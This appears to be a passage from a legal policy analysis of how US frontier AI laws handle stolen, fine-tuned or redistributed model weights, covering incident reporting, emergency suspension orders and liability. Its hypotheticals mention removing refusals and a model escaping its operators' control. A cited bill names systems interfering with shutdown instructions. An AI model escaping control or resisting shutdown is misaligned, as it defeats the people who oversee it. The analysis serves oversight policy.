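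The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or injury from the provisions on model weights and loss of control. A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

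California's 24-hour rule works badly for stolen weights. It applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft becomes one only when it results in death or injury. So a company that discovers a theft has no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, even if it has good reason to think the thieves are about to hurt someone. The rule applies once somebody has been hurt and more people are in danger. The FRONTIER Act would fix this by treating the theft itself as an incident.

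### Stolen weights that the thieves fine-tune

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a closed frontier model in March, and the company discovers the theft in April. The thieves spend a few weeks fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. In June they use the modified model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured.

Under SB 53, the company has nothing to report in April. In June the theft has resulted in bodily injury, and one injured person is enough to require a report. The company could argue that the fine-tuning and the attack caused the injury, and that the theft was only an earlier step. That argument is weak because the act also covers unauthorized modification of the weights. The company must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, which here means learning that its own model was involved in the attack.

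Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the theft in April, while the thieves were still working on the model. The government could then investigate the thieves and warn likely targets, though it could not recover every copy. California would not require a report until much of the opportunity to investigate and warn had passed.

The company has a reasonable chance of noticing the theft. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and a company that monitors its network may detect a transfer of that size. Connecting the later attack to its model will be much harder, because the thieves run the modified version on their own machines and have no reason to disclose its origin. A user identified Cursor's base model from a name in a screenshot, but criminals may not leave such a clue. The company would probably first hear of the connection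 from investigators.

### A downloaded model that causes a disaster

Suppose the developer publishes the weights and a group lawfully downloads them. The group fine-tunes the model to help with biological weapons, then uses it to help make a pathogen that kills 60 people.

Because nothing was stolen, the company's duty to report depends mainly on whether the deaths were harm from a catastrophic risk. They seem to meet that definition, since publishing the weights was a deployment, more than 50 people died, and the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company would probably have to report. It could object that the modified version is not one of "its" frontier models, but the harm also pertains to the model it published, which clearly is.

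If the same attack had killed 40 people, the company would probably not have had to report it, but it would have had to report a single injury if the group had stolen the weights. The difference makes some sense, because theft suggests a failure in the company's own security. But it means the state may hear about a small harm from a closed model and not about a much larger one from an open-weight model.

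The definition of catastrophic risk also gives the company a reason to decide that an incident does not qualify. Its report must state why the event is a critical safety incident. For this kind of incident, the company would have to admit that the risk was foreseeable and that its activities materially contributed to the harm, which few lawyers would want a client to put in writing two weeks after 60 deaths.

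Loss of control could make a smaller harm reportable. If a hospital group fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model to run equipment, and the model escapes the group's control and injures a patient, the incident fits the third category in SB 53. The act does not specify whose control must fail. The original developer could again argue that the incident did not pertain to its model, and the argument would be stronger here because the hospital group's changes might have caused the failure. The hospital group has no duty to report unless it is a frontier developer.

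The original developer has no logs from a model that runs on someone else's computer, so it learns of modifications and incidents mostly by chance, perhaps from the police, the press, or the modifier. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company identifies incidents, but it doesn't require the company to trace copies of its models. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's.

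Licences raise a further problem, because many restrict what people may do with published weights. If a licence bans weapons work and a downloader fine-tunes the model for it, the downloader has arguably made an "unauthorized modification" of the weights. Under SB 53, this would matter only if someone was hurt. Under the FRONTIER Act, every prohibited fine-tune could become a federal incident as soon as the developer learned of it. The drafters probably did not intend this. The bill lists modification beside access and exfiltration, which suggests a breach of the developer's security, and people can get published weights without one. Still, the Commerce Department should clarify this if Congress passes the bill.

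The table applies both measures to these events, assuming that the original is a frontier model.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy closed weights; nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| Thieves fine-tune the weights; one person is injured | Report within 15 days | Theft already reportable |
| Group fine-tunes a downloaded model for a weapon; 40 people die | Probably no report | Probably no report |
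| The same attack kills 60 people | Probably a report within 15 days | Probably a report within 72 hours |
| Downloader breaks the licence by removing refusals; nobody is hurt | No report | Arguable, but probably no report |

The assumption behind the table matters most for open-weight models. Those with published compute estimates were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below that threshold. If a modified version of Kimi K2.5 caused a disaster, California law would not require Moonshot to report it.

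### What the public can learn from the reports

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was not designed to give the public quick information about incidents. It exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use that law to obtain one. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may share reports with the Legislature, the governor, federal authorities or state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

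Starting January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents it has reviewed and removes identifying details. Readers might not learn how many of those incidents involved modified models. Under the act, an incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The report does not have to include whether anyone had modified the model, or who. The state could learn this from the descriptions only if developers chose to include it.

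Enforcement would be easier to see, because a lawsuit over an unreported incident would put at least some of the facts on the public record. But only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the act, and they would first have to find out about the incident. For a modified model, the best evidence might be on the modifier's computer.

The FRONTIER Act would keep individual reports confidential and have the government publish anonymous totals, starting in 2028. The Commerce Department could require extra information in incident reports, so it could ask about modification without a new law. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per day of violation.

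### Licensees who remove AI labels

Outside the frontier acts, California does require original developers to respond when someone else modifies their systems. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and took effect on August 2, 2026. It is meant to help people recognize AI-generated content and applies regardless of how much compute a developer used. As passed, it covered any company whose generative AI system had more than a million monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. The company had to include a "latent disclosure", a hidden label that software can read, in the images, video and audio its system produced. The label identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation.

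Someone who modifies a system may be able to remove the part that adds the label. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 16 hearing, describes how SB 942 dealt with this. The provider had to require its licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to add the label. If the provider knew that a licensee had removed this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The duty to revoke therefore arose from a third party's modification, which under SB 53 is not enough to require a new report.

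Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, revised it with SB 1000. As amended on June 9, SB 1000 cut the time for revoking a licence from 96 hours to 72. It also narrowed the provider's duty, which applied only to an "identifiable" licensee and did not include monitoring or investigating what licensees did.

Without these changes, the developer of an open-weight model that learned of an anonymous copy might have had to revoke the licence of someone it could not find. It might also have worried that a court would expect it to search the internet for modified versions. TechNet, a technology trade association, still complained that the bill left "the burden of policing downstream compliance" to developers. It wanted the law to put duties directly on licensees.

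### Whether an open-source licence can be revoked

In late June, GitHub, which hosts software code, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking for further changes. The coalition objected to a state law ordering developers to withdraw permission to use their work, because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. Other developers build on open-source code because they know its author cannot later withdraw permission, and such an order undermines that confidence.

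*Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!* (Kühn, 2026) replied that the coalition had misdescribed how these licences work, and that the AI systems in question were not open source anyway. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), a template letter for supporters to send to legislators, said that the GNU General Public License (GPL) can already accommodate this kind of legal duty. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organization that works with video evidence, found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive and defended licence termination as "a necessary tool".

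Kühn is right that a user's actions can still end an "irrevocable" licence. The GPL, for example, withdraws permission from people who break its conditions. But a licensor can do this only if the licence contains the relevant condition. The Apache License, which Black Forest Labs has used for some image models, grants its copyright permission irrevocably and has no condition about keeping a label. The company could write a different licence for its next model, but forbidding people to remove a feature would conflict with the freedom to modify that open-source licences are supposed to protect.

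It also doesn't help much to show that the models are not truly open source. Free-software advocates often don't call a model open source if its developer hasn't shared the training data or code. But if the developer has released the weights under the Apache License, the licence terms are the same whatever people call the model.

### The final version of SB 1000

Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes a new procedure that largely avoids the licence problem. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission to use the system or to notify the licensee that the system does not comply and that the licensee must report back.

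A licensee that receives this notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system and making it available, including any copies or modified versions. It must also tell the provider which it has done. If the licensee does not report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

Suppose a company publishes an image model under the Apache License, and an app maker it knows by name removes the labels. A researcher sends the company proof at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Thursday to send the app maker a notice, and the app maker then has until noon the next Monday to fix the system or withdraw it. The company never has to revoke the licence, because the statute itself requires the app maker to stop. This requirement partly meets TechNet's request for direct duties on licensees, although the company must still send the notice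 and report an app maker that ignores it.

If the provider chooses to send a notice, the two deadlines add up to a week, whereas SB 942 required revocation within four days. The procedure applies only to people the provider can identify. It is unclear from the law firm's account whether that includes someone known only by a username, although a provider could often send a notice to such a user. Others who have already downloaded the unlabelled version may keep using it unless the provider knows about them.

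Because the provider has no duty to monitor, it can avoid much of the work by not looking for violations. An outsider can still force it to act by sending convincing evidence, which anyone can collect by generating an image and checking it for a label. Dangerous fine-tuning is much harder to prove from outside, but the same procedure could work for some frontier models. If a frontier developer learns that a named customer has removed a model's safeguards against weapons work, SB 53 does not require it to warn the customer or inform the state before anyone is hurt. California's rules are stricter in this respect for missing image labels.

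SB 1000 may also make the modifier directly responsible. The act no longer requires a system to have a million monthly users, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). It covers anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Someone who fine-tunes an image model and posts the result could well be covered, and would then have to provide labels and a way to check them, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

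## Orders to shut down or suspend a model, and whether they reach modified copies

Incident reports are most useful if someone can then stop the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, and the FRONTIER Act would let the federal government order a suspension. Both measures are hard to apply to copies that other people have modified and run on their own computers.

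### California's shutdown duty

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

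A company that had published a model's weights would have had to stop its own service and any custom versions on its servers, but not the copies other people had downloaded.

The developer also had to describe in its safety and security protocol when it would carry out a full shutdown. In doing so, it had to consider whether shutting down the model or a particular derivative could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a power company might depend on a customized version.

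SB 53 has no such duty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the July 2025 proposal on shutdown was "a disclosure requirement only". The enacted act dropped it. A large developer's framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and a company might mention shutdown there, but it does not have to disclose whether it can shut its model down.

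### How a federal emergency order would work

Section 8 of the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending".

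The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels, or make it depend on whether the company has particular safeguards. For example, a company might have to take down a model's weights and close its fine-tuning service but could keep answering ordinary queries.

The process starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent risk. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides the danger is too imminent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another one against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

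To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is in effect. The final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant assessment methods, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts.

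Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1. The company has until June 11 to request an expedited hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the company requests one on the last day, the Secretary has until July 11 to decide. The provisional order lapses on July 16, which could leave only five days to issue a final order. A final order issued on July 14 would last until October 12.

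The company generally cannot challenge a provisional order in court before a final order exists, unless it argues that the act is unconstitutional. Once there is a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Suing does not suspend the order. The company can also ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

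Anyone who violates an order that binds them faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of the violation. A willful violation is a crime that carries up to ten years in prison.

### Which models an order would cover

Under section 8(d)(3), an order that names a frontier model also applies to any model made by modifying the named model's weights, unless the order provides otherwise. The bill lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization, merging and pruning (removing weights that contribute little to a model's output) as modifications.

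Unlike SB 1047, section 8 sets no upper limit on the amount of modification, so an order would still cover a version that had received more training from the modifier than from the original developer. The order would also apply regardless of who modified the model, and whether they did so before or after it was issued.

Without this default, a company could get around an order by fine-tuning the suspended model for an hour, giving it a new name and claiming that the order was about a different model. The default also saves officials from listing every version during an emergency, when nobody may have a complete list.

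The drawback is that an order also covers harmless versions. If a company hosts 500 custom versions of a model for its customers, and one of them is a hospital's tool for summarizing clinical notes, an order suspending deployment of the original would stop that tool too, unless the Secretary exempted it. The hospital could not request the expedited hearing or apply to have the order lifted, because the bill gives those rights only to the frontier developer.

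A separate provision extends an order to any model that someone trains "in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of the named model, if they develop it after the government serves the order. Internal representations are the numbers a model computes between receiving an input and giving an answer. This provision covers distillation, which SB 1047 probably left out. The bill sets no threshold for a "substantial part", so a company that used a suspended model's answers only for an early stage of training could argue that its own model was outside the order.

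The time limit leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company distilled its frontier model into a small one in May, and the Secretary suspends the large model in June. The order does not automatically cover the small model, even if it has the same dangerous ability. The bill preserves the Secretary's authority to name further models, but section 8 gives the Secretary power only over frontier models, and a distilled model will usually fall far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the company had made the small model by pruning the large one, the order would cover it regardless of when it was made.

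### Whom an order would bind

Section 8(d)(2) binds the developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns. It binds anyone else only if they have actual notice of the order and act "in concert or participation" with one of those parties in the suspended activity.

This wording closely follows Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs injunctions. Courts have long held that an injunction does not bind a stranger who independently does what it forbids someone else to do. Section 8 also gives the Secretary power only over "a frontier developer's" activities. The clause on modified models therefore expands what the developer and its partners must stop deploying or using, without adding to the people who must obey.

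Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model in March. A logistics company with no ties to the developer downloads them, fine-tunes the model on its delivery records and runs it on its own servers. In June, the Secretary suspends deployment of the original because people are using it to design a pathogen.

The order covers the logistics company's model but almost certainly does not bind the company, so the company could keep using the model the next day. The company isn't an affiliate or a successor of the developer. It also isn't an "assign", meaning someone who has received another person's rights, because an ordinary open-weight licence does not transfer the developer's rights. Running the model on its own does not count as acting in concert with the developer, even if the company has read the order.

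The civil penalty applies only to people the order binds. The criminal provision is worded more broadly, covering "a person that willfully violates" an order. A prosecutor might try to use it against the company, though it is hard to see how the company could violate an order that does not bind it.

The logistics company's position would be different if it depended on the developer. If the developer was helping it update the model, or a cloud business owned by the developer was running the model for it, that help or service would probably have to stop. The order could bind the logistics company too if it knew about the order and continued the arrangement. An independent website that kept offering the developer's own upload after learning of the order would probably be participating in the deployment, but someone who reposted a copy they had downloaded earlier probably would not be.

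Proving actual notice could be difficult at first. Under the bill, the Secretary must publish final orders but need not publish provisional ones. For up to 45 days, the developer's partners might not know about the order unless the developer or the government told them.

The table assumes that an order suspends all deployment and internal use of the original model.

| Situation after the order | Does the order cover the model? | Does it bind the person running or offering it? |
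|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts its own fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes |
| Developer hosts a customer's fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes |
| Independent website knowingly keeps offering the developer's upload | Yes | Probably |
| Unaffiliated company runs a fine-tuned copy it downloaded earlier | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Unaffiliated competitor distills the model after the order | Yes | Almost certainly not |
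| Developer hosts a small model it distilled before the order | Probably not | Yes, but it may keep offering the small model |

### What an official could do about a downloaded copy

The simplest course is to tell the logistics company about the danger and ask it to stop. A company that only wants to plan deliveries may well agree, but a group that has fine-tuned the model to help with weapons will not. Ordinary criminal law would be the more obvious way to deal with that group.

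The Secretary could issue an order directly against the logistics company only if it were a frontier developer, which depends on whether the compute used to train the original model counts as the company's own. The same ambiguity affects who must produce transparency reports, but here it would determine whether the government could shut down the model. In a real emergency, officials would have a strong reason to argue that the original compute counts. They would still have to find each modifier, serve it with an order and show that its own activity presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

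Older federal laws might offer another way to restrict the logistics company's model. Section 8 would be the only means federal officials had to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the logistics company is not a frontier developer, so this limit would not protect it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identified the Defense Production Act, the Export Administration Regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as particularly promising for federal oversight without new legislation. But its subject was how to track and license frontier models and hardware. Export rules mainly govern transfers to other countries and foreign nationals, and the emergency powers act deals with threats from abroad, so neither is an obvious basis for making an American company switch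 off a model on its own servers.

A closed model is much easier to withdraw than an open one, as events in 2026 showed. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, news reports said that the federal government and a company using the models had found a way around some of their safeguards. The Mythos family then became unavailable to the public. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss discussed the episode shortly before the FRONTIER Act reached Congress, and listed the Commerce Department's export-control directives among the government's existing tools. They warned that action after release "will not always be successfully executed, particularly with open source models".

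Even an order against the original developer may be hard to maintain once the weights are public. The Secretary must lift an order if the suspended activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. With thousands of copies in circulation, the developer could argue that restoring its download page would add almost nothing to the danger. The government could reply that an official download still helps new users find the model. That argument is reasonable in the first days after release but weakens as copies spread.

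### A shutdown duty for the company running the model

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would revive SB 1047's shutdown duty at the federal level. The Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop an AI system from running, cut off its users or suspend individual accounts.

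The department could order a company to use that ability after a "covered incident". Examples include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or behaving in a way its developer or operator did not intend and killing at least ten people. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

The bill has no clause on modified copies, but it applies to the company that runs a system and offers it to others, regardless of who trained the underlying model. The company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and the computing used to develop it must have cost more than $100 million. A business that hosted its own fine-tuned version of someone else's model could meet these tests, and would then have to be able to shut that version down itself. A company under an order would also have to notify the system's operators and users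 as far as practicable, so businesses that had built on a hosted model would be more likely to learn of the order.

The logistics company would not be covered, because it uses its model only internally. A small group with a dangerous fine-tune would be far below the revenue threshold. The department would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so the definitions could expand to cover more companies. But a rule could not give a developer the technical ability to stop a copy on someone else's computer.

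### Reactions to the clause on modified models

No law firm, open-source group or safety organization appears to have published an analysis of section 8(d)(3). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* covers section 8's time limits, court review and penalties but omits this provision. The title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, gives the group's overall view of the bill. On July 28, Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the public argument since then has mostly been about state law. The bill also moved quickly, going from discussion draft to introduction in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

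Open-source developers would have reason to object to the wording. A business whose lawyers read that an order "applies to any model" made from the original might shut down a harmless fine-tune, or avoid open-weight models altogether, even though the order did not bind the business. Congress could prevent this by stating that the clause imposes no duties on anyone not covered by section 8(d)(2).

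Safety organizations could object that an order stops the versions a developer can still supervise but leaves third parties' modified versions running. Fixing that would require a power to order modifiers to stop, a way to notify them, and a right for them to be heard. Holding a hearing within 30 days is manageable for one large developer, but much less so for thousands of people with downloaded copies. An order that covered modifiers would also do little about those who are anonymous or abroad.

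The clause could still change. Trahan released a revised outline of the bill on November 19, 2026, but had not published the new text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass his own bill before the session ends in January.

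## Deciding who is liable when a modified model causes harm

When a modified model harms someone, the state may sue a company for breaking a frontier AI act and collect a civil penalty, and the victim may sue for damages to compensate for the injury. A company can owe either one without the other. The acts in California and New York deal only with the penalty.

### What the state penalties cover

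Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty section in AGORA's copy of the act doesn't mention those developers.

In the earlier example, a group fine-tuned a downloaded model and used it to make a pathogen that killed 60 people. If the original developer reports those deaths two months late, it may owe the state up to $1 million for the delay, whether or not it was to blame for the deaths. If it reports on time and has followed its framework, it owes nothing under the act, even if publishing the model was reckless. The victims' families receive nothing under the act either way.

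SB 53 leaves compensation to other laws. Its duties apply in addition to any others a company has, and it does not limit existing rights or remedies. A developer that fully complies with SB 53 when it releases a model can therefore still lose a lawsuit over that release.

The amended RAISE Act has almost the same list of violations. The New York State Senate text rules out private lawsuits over violations of the act but preserves victims' rights under other laws. It also lets a large frontier developer argue that another person is responsible for the harm, and whoever modified the model would be an obvious person to blame. Illinois' act does not let victims sue over violations either, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let California's Attorney General seek damages from a developer that broke its duty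 of care.

### New York's clause on intervening actors

The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 came closer to deciding when an original developer was responsible for someone else's actions. Its definition of critical harm, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), addressed harm by "an intervening human actor", such as someone who modified the model. It attributed such harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in causing it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

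Because the clause was part of a definition, it helped determine whether a developer had broken the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but not who had to compensate the victims. The Attorney General could seek penalties and court orders under the act, but not damages.

An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Legislature was much stricter, making developers responsible if their activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for another person to inflict the harm. Suppose a chemist downloads a frontier model, fine-tunes it on toxicology papers and uses it to make a nerve agent that injures 150 people. Under the earlier wording, the Attorney General would mainly have had to prove that the model substantially helped the chemist. The June wording also required proof that such an attack was a probable consequence of publishing the weights. That would be difficult to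 prove, because nearly everyone who downloads a model uses it harmlessly.

The June conditions would be easier to meet if the chemist had used the developer's own fine-tuning service. The developer would have had the training data on its computers, so it could have noticed the subject and refused the job.

The earlier version of the bill would also have stopped developers from using contracts to shift liability to their customers, and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. The Legislature dropped both provisions before passing it.

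The March 2026 amendment removed the intervening-actor clause along with the rest of the original article. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the replacement as broader because it no longer mentions a "probable consequence" or a "substantial factor". The new definition of risk is broader, since the developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm, but it determines what developers must assess and report and does not affect who pays for an injury.

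Critics of SB 1047 sometimes treated it as a liability law. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* objected that the bill made original developers responsible for models others had deployed or modified, and that developers would have to prove they were not responsible. The passed text left the burden of proof with the Attorney General, who would have had to establish all three conditions, and the developer could still have blamed someone else. The objection about modified models is more persuasive against the earlier version, which did not require the other person's conduct to be foreseeable or preventable.

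### A negligence claim over a modified model

Without a special rule, victims have to rely on tort law. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to write malicious software. A small firm fine-tunes away the refusals and posts the result online. A criminal downloads the firm's version and uses it to write a program that disables a hospital's equipment, and a patient suffers a permanent injury. The police never find the criminal, so the patient sues the company and the firm.

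Tort law has no compute threshold, so a plaintiff could bring a tort claim over any open-weight model that is too small for the frontier acts to cover.

The patient's simplest claim is negligence. California makes people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316, a bill on AI and civil liability. To win against the company, she must show that it owed her a duty of care, that publishing the model in this form was careless, and that the carelessness caused her injury.

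Much depends on what the company could foresee. The patient can easily show that someone was likely to remove the refusals, because people routinely do this to popular open-weight models. She also has to show that removing them was likely to lead to this kind of harm. Her argument is strong if the company's own tests showed that a fine-tuned version could break into practice systems, but much weaker if the model could write only the sort of code that anyone can find with a search engine.

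The victim may have more trouble proving causation. The company can argue that if it had kept its model private, the criminal would have used another one, which may be true if several open-weight models were equally good at the task. The developers of the other models could make the same argument, which is frustrating for victims but hard to refute on the facts.

The company will also argue that the criminal's actions broke the chain of causation between its release of the model and the injury. A deliberate crime sometimes does break that chain, but it generally does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because it made that crime more likely. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable when a burglar comes through the door and attacks a tenant.

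Courts are more reluctant to apply this reasoning when the defendant has no relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun manufacturers owed shooting victims no duty of care in marketing and distributing their guns. An AI company would probably rely on that case. The patient could respond that a company choosing whether to publish weights has more control over the danger than a manufacturer whose guns pass through several dealers.

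Her negligence claim against the firm is simpler because the firm deliberately removed a safeguard and offered the modified model to strangers. The firm can still argue that the criminal would have used another model, and it may have too little money to pay her even if she wins.

### Product liability and altered products

The patient could also claim that the model was a defective product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. But the defect must usually exist when the product leaves the manufacturer's control, so courts have developed rules for products that someone else later alters.

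New York's rule on modified products can favor manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker injured his hand. The state's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because someone else had substantially altered a safe machine, even though the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. An AI company could compare its model's refusals to the gate and argue that whoever removed them substantially altered a safe product.

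But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard proceed, because the manufacturer might have deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. The patient could argue that weights published for anyone to change are more like that forklift. The company would reply that it wanted people to adapt the model, not remove its refusals. A court would have to decide whether permission to modify a model includes permission to modify its safeguards, and the licence would be important evidence.

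A manufacturer may also have to warn people about a modification even when it would not otherwise be liable for it. The New York court recognized this duty in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder. A warning would not have helped the hospital patient, because the firm removed the refusals on purpose. But a warning could help a hospital group that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes without knowing that this may weaken its refusals.

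California's standard jury instruction is less favorable to manufacturers. A modification is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it is therefore considered the sole cause of the harm. Removing a model's refusals is too common to qualify, so the manufacturer would need a different defense.

It is also unclear whether a model is a product at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed over the company's chatbot app, which a teenager had used before his suicide. She also let claims against Google proceed, partly because the teenager's mother had plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component of the app. The ruling decided only whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. It suggests that a company can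 face a product claim over technology that another company has built into an app, but the case did not involve a third party modifying a model without its developer's help.

### Using a risk assessment as evidence

The transparency acts could make it easier to prove what a company foresaw. Suppose the company disclosed, in the summary of risk assessments in its transparency report, that training its model on a few hundred examples had made it write malicious software on request. Courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the patient could use the report to show that the company had expected someone to do what the firm did.

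The full assessment would be more useful to the plaintiff than the summary. A court could order the company to hand it over, including anything redacted from the published version. The public-records exemption for incident reports does not by itself stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copies. Courts usually do not allow improvements made after an injury to be used as evidence that a company was careless beforehand, but that rule would not protect an assessment written before the release.

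But a developer can foresee a modification without being careless. An assessment could also help a developer by showing that it took the danger seriously and had good reason to think the danger was small. OpenAI could use the results of its hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b this way. The patient would need to show that a reasonable company would not have published the model given the evidence available.

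This use of assessments gives companies another reason not to test modified versions. But skipping the tests would not be a reliable defense in a negligence case, because a court can ask what the company should have known. If independent researchers had already removed the refusals from the company's previous model in an afternoon, the company could hardly claim that nobody could have predicted that someone would do the same to the new one.

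A victim might also argue that a company's violation of a frontier act was itself evidence of carelessness. This argument would work best if the company had promised in its framework to keep a dangerous model's weights private and published them anyway. A missing transparency report would rarely help the victim, who would have to show that publishing the report would have prevented the injury.

### The AI LEAD Act

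The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals, groups of victims, and state and federal attorneys general sue under federal law over harm from AI systems. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* text applies to systems of any size and covers financial and reputational harm as well as injury and death. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on August 3, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers non-consensual intimate images.

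A developer could be liable for designing its product carelessly, giving inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or supplying a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Liability for a defective product would be strict, so the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every possible precaution.

The bill holds a "deployer", meaning someone who uses or operates an AI system, liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function, design or use that the developer had not "authorized or reasonably anticipated" when the system left its control. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. The original developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification.

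This rule would protect the company much less than it might expect. Removing a model's refusals changes how the model works, but a developer that publishes weights can reasonably anticipate that someone will do it. On the natural reading, the change is therefore not a substantial modification, even if the licence forbids it. The company would then lose the exemption, and a published assessment describing the modification would make it harder to deny having anticipated the change.

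The same reading would prevent the patient from using the special rule against the firm, but she would not need it. The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs" a system, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning. The firm would therefore be liable as a developer itself, and both defendants could face the same kinds of claims.

Even if a court found a substantial modification, the company could still be liable. The exemption covers only strict liability, so the patient could claim that the company had been careless in designing the model or warning people about it. The exemption also covers only harm "solely caused" by the modification, so it would not apply if a jury thought that the original design had contributed.

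The bill also says that a deployer may be liable to the same extent as the original developer if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. An American hospital that ran a fine-tuned version of a Chinese model could have to pay for a defect that existed before the hospital started using the model. The hospital could try to recover the money from the developer, and the bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The bill has no matching rule that makes the original developer pay when the modifier can't.

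### California's AB 316

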